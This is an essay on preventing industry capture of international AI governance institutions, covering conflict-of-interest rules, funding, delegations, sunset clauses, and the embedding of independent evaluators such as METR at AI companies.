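Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort, and outsiders need it to check whether other safeguards are working. Recusal, which means keeping people with a conflict out of a decision, works well when the question concerns one company but badly when it concerns the whole industry. If five of 40 experts have ties to the company in question, the other 35 can decide. But if 25 have ties to some AI developer and all must withdraw from a discussion of mandatory testing, the remaining 15 may lack the necessary expertise. An institution could instead let the 25 give evidence in public and leave the conclusions to the others.

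An institution also needs a rule on conflicts of interest for people still serving in it. The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has industry representatives on its board. According to Berman, its 2015 ethics code puts the goal of ending those diseases ahead of any board member's interests when the two conflict.

Public funding stops companies from threatening to withdraw their money, but a large government contributor can make the same threat, as the Bustani case showed. Capping any one government's share would help. Governments could also charge AI companies a compulsory fee and pay it into a common fund, so that the industry bears the cost without any company choosing how much to give.

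Governments could agree to keep company employees out of their delegations, or at least to publish each delegate's employer and who paid for the trip. A small country may object that it has no AI specialists of its own and depends on a company's. At the International Labour Organization, businesses have less reason to conceal their involvement because they have an open role. Each member state sends four delegates, two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers, and each delegate votes separately. An AI institution could also give companies their own category of delegate, but without a vote.

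Paying for attendance would help countries and groups that cannot afford specialists or travel. The Codex Trust Fund, which Berman cites, helps developing countries take part in setting food standards. She also recommends that institutions seek out groups that represent the public interest. If 30 funded delegates each attended three meetings a year at each forum, at $5,000 a trip, the annual cost would be $450,000 for one forum and $2.25 million for five, so paid attendance is cheaper in a centralised system.

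Inviting civil society groups and academics to international AI forums does not guarantee them influence. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that their meaningful participation remained limited even though governments had gradually expanded their opportunities to take part. Participants at a Geneva event that the Global Network Initiative reported on similarly thought that international AI forums had failed to show how outside contributions affected the results. Organisers could address this by publishing the main proposals they receive, with reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

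Mixed-nationality inspection teams put some distance between inspectors and the companies they examine, as central supervision did for European banks. But the host state may resist. Governments can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country. An AI treaty could limit such refusals, but the United States and China would probably be reluctant to admit each other's citizens to their most advanced data centres. They might accept inspectors from third countries more readily.

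Outside review works best when the reviewers answer to different people than the body they review, as was true of the parliamentarians who examined the WHO's response to swine flu. Similarly, the InterAcademy Council, a federation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010, after the IPCC published a mistaken claim about how soon Himalayan glaciers could disappear. The council recommended a strict conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC adopted the following year. National academies could review the procedures of the UN's AI panel in the same way, without being able to change its findings.

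Cihon and colleagues suggest sunset clauses, under which a rule or institution expires unless its members renew it. These clauses make captured rules easier to remove and suit a technology that changes quickly. But they also give an industry that opposes regulation repeated chances to end a good rule. A rule with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each renewal has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five. If renewal requires consensus, the industry needs the support of only one government to block it. A compulsory review would be safer, with the old rule staying in force until members agree on a new one.

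### The cost of keeping companies out

Excluding companies, as the WHO's tobacco convention excludes the tobacco industry, could help AI institutions resist capture, but they would lose much more knowledge than the convention did. Companies developed nearly 90 per cent of the most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*. Independent laboratories can test cigarettes without the manufacturer's cooperation, but they cannot test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company agrees to give them access or a law requires it to.

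Excluding AI companies could also fail to reduce information capture. A rule-maker that never met them would still need facts about their models, and would have to rely on what the companies published or told governments. It would have fewer chances to ask about what they left out.

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026), forums rarely state why companies are taking part, how organisers will use their contributions or what the companies must do in return. The paper recommends "role-based participation", reporting that independent parties can assess, and accountability built into the institution. For example, a forum might invite a company to present test results and answer questions, require it to give reviewers the underlying data, and exclude it from drafting the rule.

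The paper draws on a survey of 32 private-sector participants, whose most common answer was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve results for both their organisations and the public. The Center accepts that a sample this small cannot represent the private sector, and the companies that answered may be unusually sympathetic to regulation. Some may also hope that strict rules would hold back their rivals. Still, the answers are a reason not to assume that every company will resist stronger accountability.

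### Evaluators inside the companies

A recent experiment tests whether outsiders can learn what companies know without giving the companies more influence over rules. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

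These terms are better than earlier ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, Anthropic could have blocked its publication. The company made no redactions, and they did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's review. But a veto can influence a report even if nobody uses it, because the authors know it exists.

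The new access soon led to a public disagreement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another disagreement, over how Anthropic reported the effect of AI on its research speed. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

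Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the kinds of evidence affected. That freedom makes secret censorship harder, but it does not let other researchers check the conclusions.

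OpenAI announced a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This gives the company some control over what the assessors examine and when they publish.

SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic's employees and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. Gyges wrote this before Anthropic published its terms and before METR's public disagreements, which suggest that METR is willing to criticise the company. The point about authority still holds, because METR can only publish, whereas bank supervisors can order a bank to hold more capital. Anthropic says that evaluators should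 not hold equity in the company or depend on it, and METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. But METR depends on companies for access to their models and free use of them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why it matters who chooses and pays evaluators. Factories there had hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a reform that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Under the reform, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

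Governments could apply the same principle to AI by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a public fund. They could also require evaluators to send unredacted reports to a public authority, which would protect trade secrets without letting companies decide who sees the evidence. An international verification body could begin this way, using evaluators who already know the companies' systems.

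### Monitoring fragmentation and avoiding a bad central body

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues advised governments to watch how the existing forums developed before deciding whether to centralise. They suggested monitoring three things:

- conflict, or how far the forums' rules and principles contradict each other;
- coordination, or what the forums do to support each other's work;
- "catalyst", or whether the forums fill gaps without a central authority telling them to.

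Researchers could survey experts, map which forums cite each other, and use language software to find contradictions between texts. Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordination board could review the results regularly. They also warned that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it might be hard to reform and might block something better.

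They expected fragmentation to persist, and it has, despite some coordination. Canada and France proposed an international AI panel in 2018, which the United States blocked at the G7. The idea moved to the OECD and in 2020 became the Global Partnership on AI, which merged with the OECD's own AI work in 2024.

The evidence on conflict and gaps is less encouraging. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that the US and China, the two leading AI powers, were moving further apart. The gaps that Cihon and colleagues identified in 2020 included AI-enabled cyber warfare and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Six years later, there is no binding global agreement dedicated to either. This strengthens the case for a central body with a narrow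 task, such as verifying limits on the most dangerous systems, more than the case for one that covers all of AI.

Nobody has created a powerful central AI institution, so the warning that a badly designed one would be hard to fix remains untested. Experience at the International Seabed Authority supports the warning, because electing a new Secretary-General did not change the voting rule that favours the technical commission. The safest time to change an AI institution's voting rules and conflict-of-interest policy is before companies and governments have an interest in keeping them.

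The monitoring plan also doesn't measure capture. Forums could score well on all three measures, with consistent rules and no gaps, because one industry wrote the text they all adopted. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026) describes tools meant to bring coherence to the growing number of AI initiatives. Anyone mapping these initiatives could also record who attends each forum, who pays the attendees, and which of their proposals appear in the final rules.
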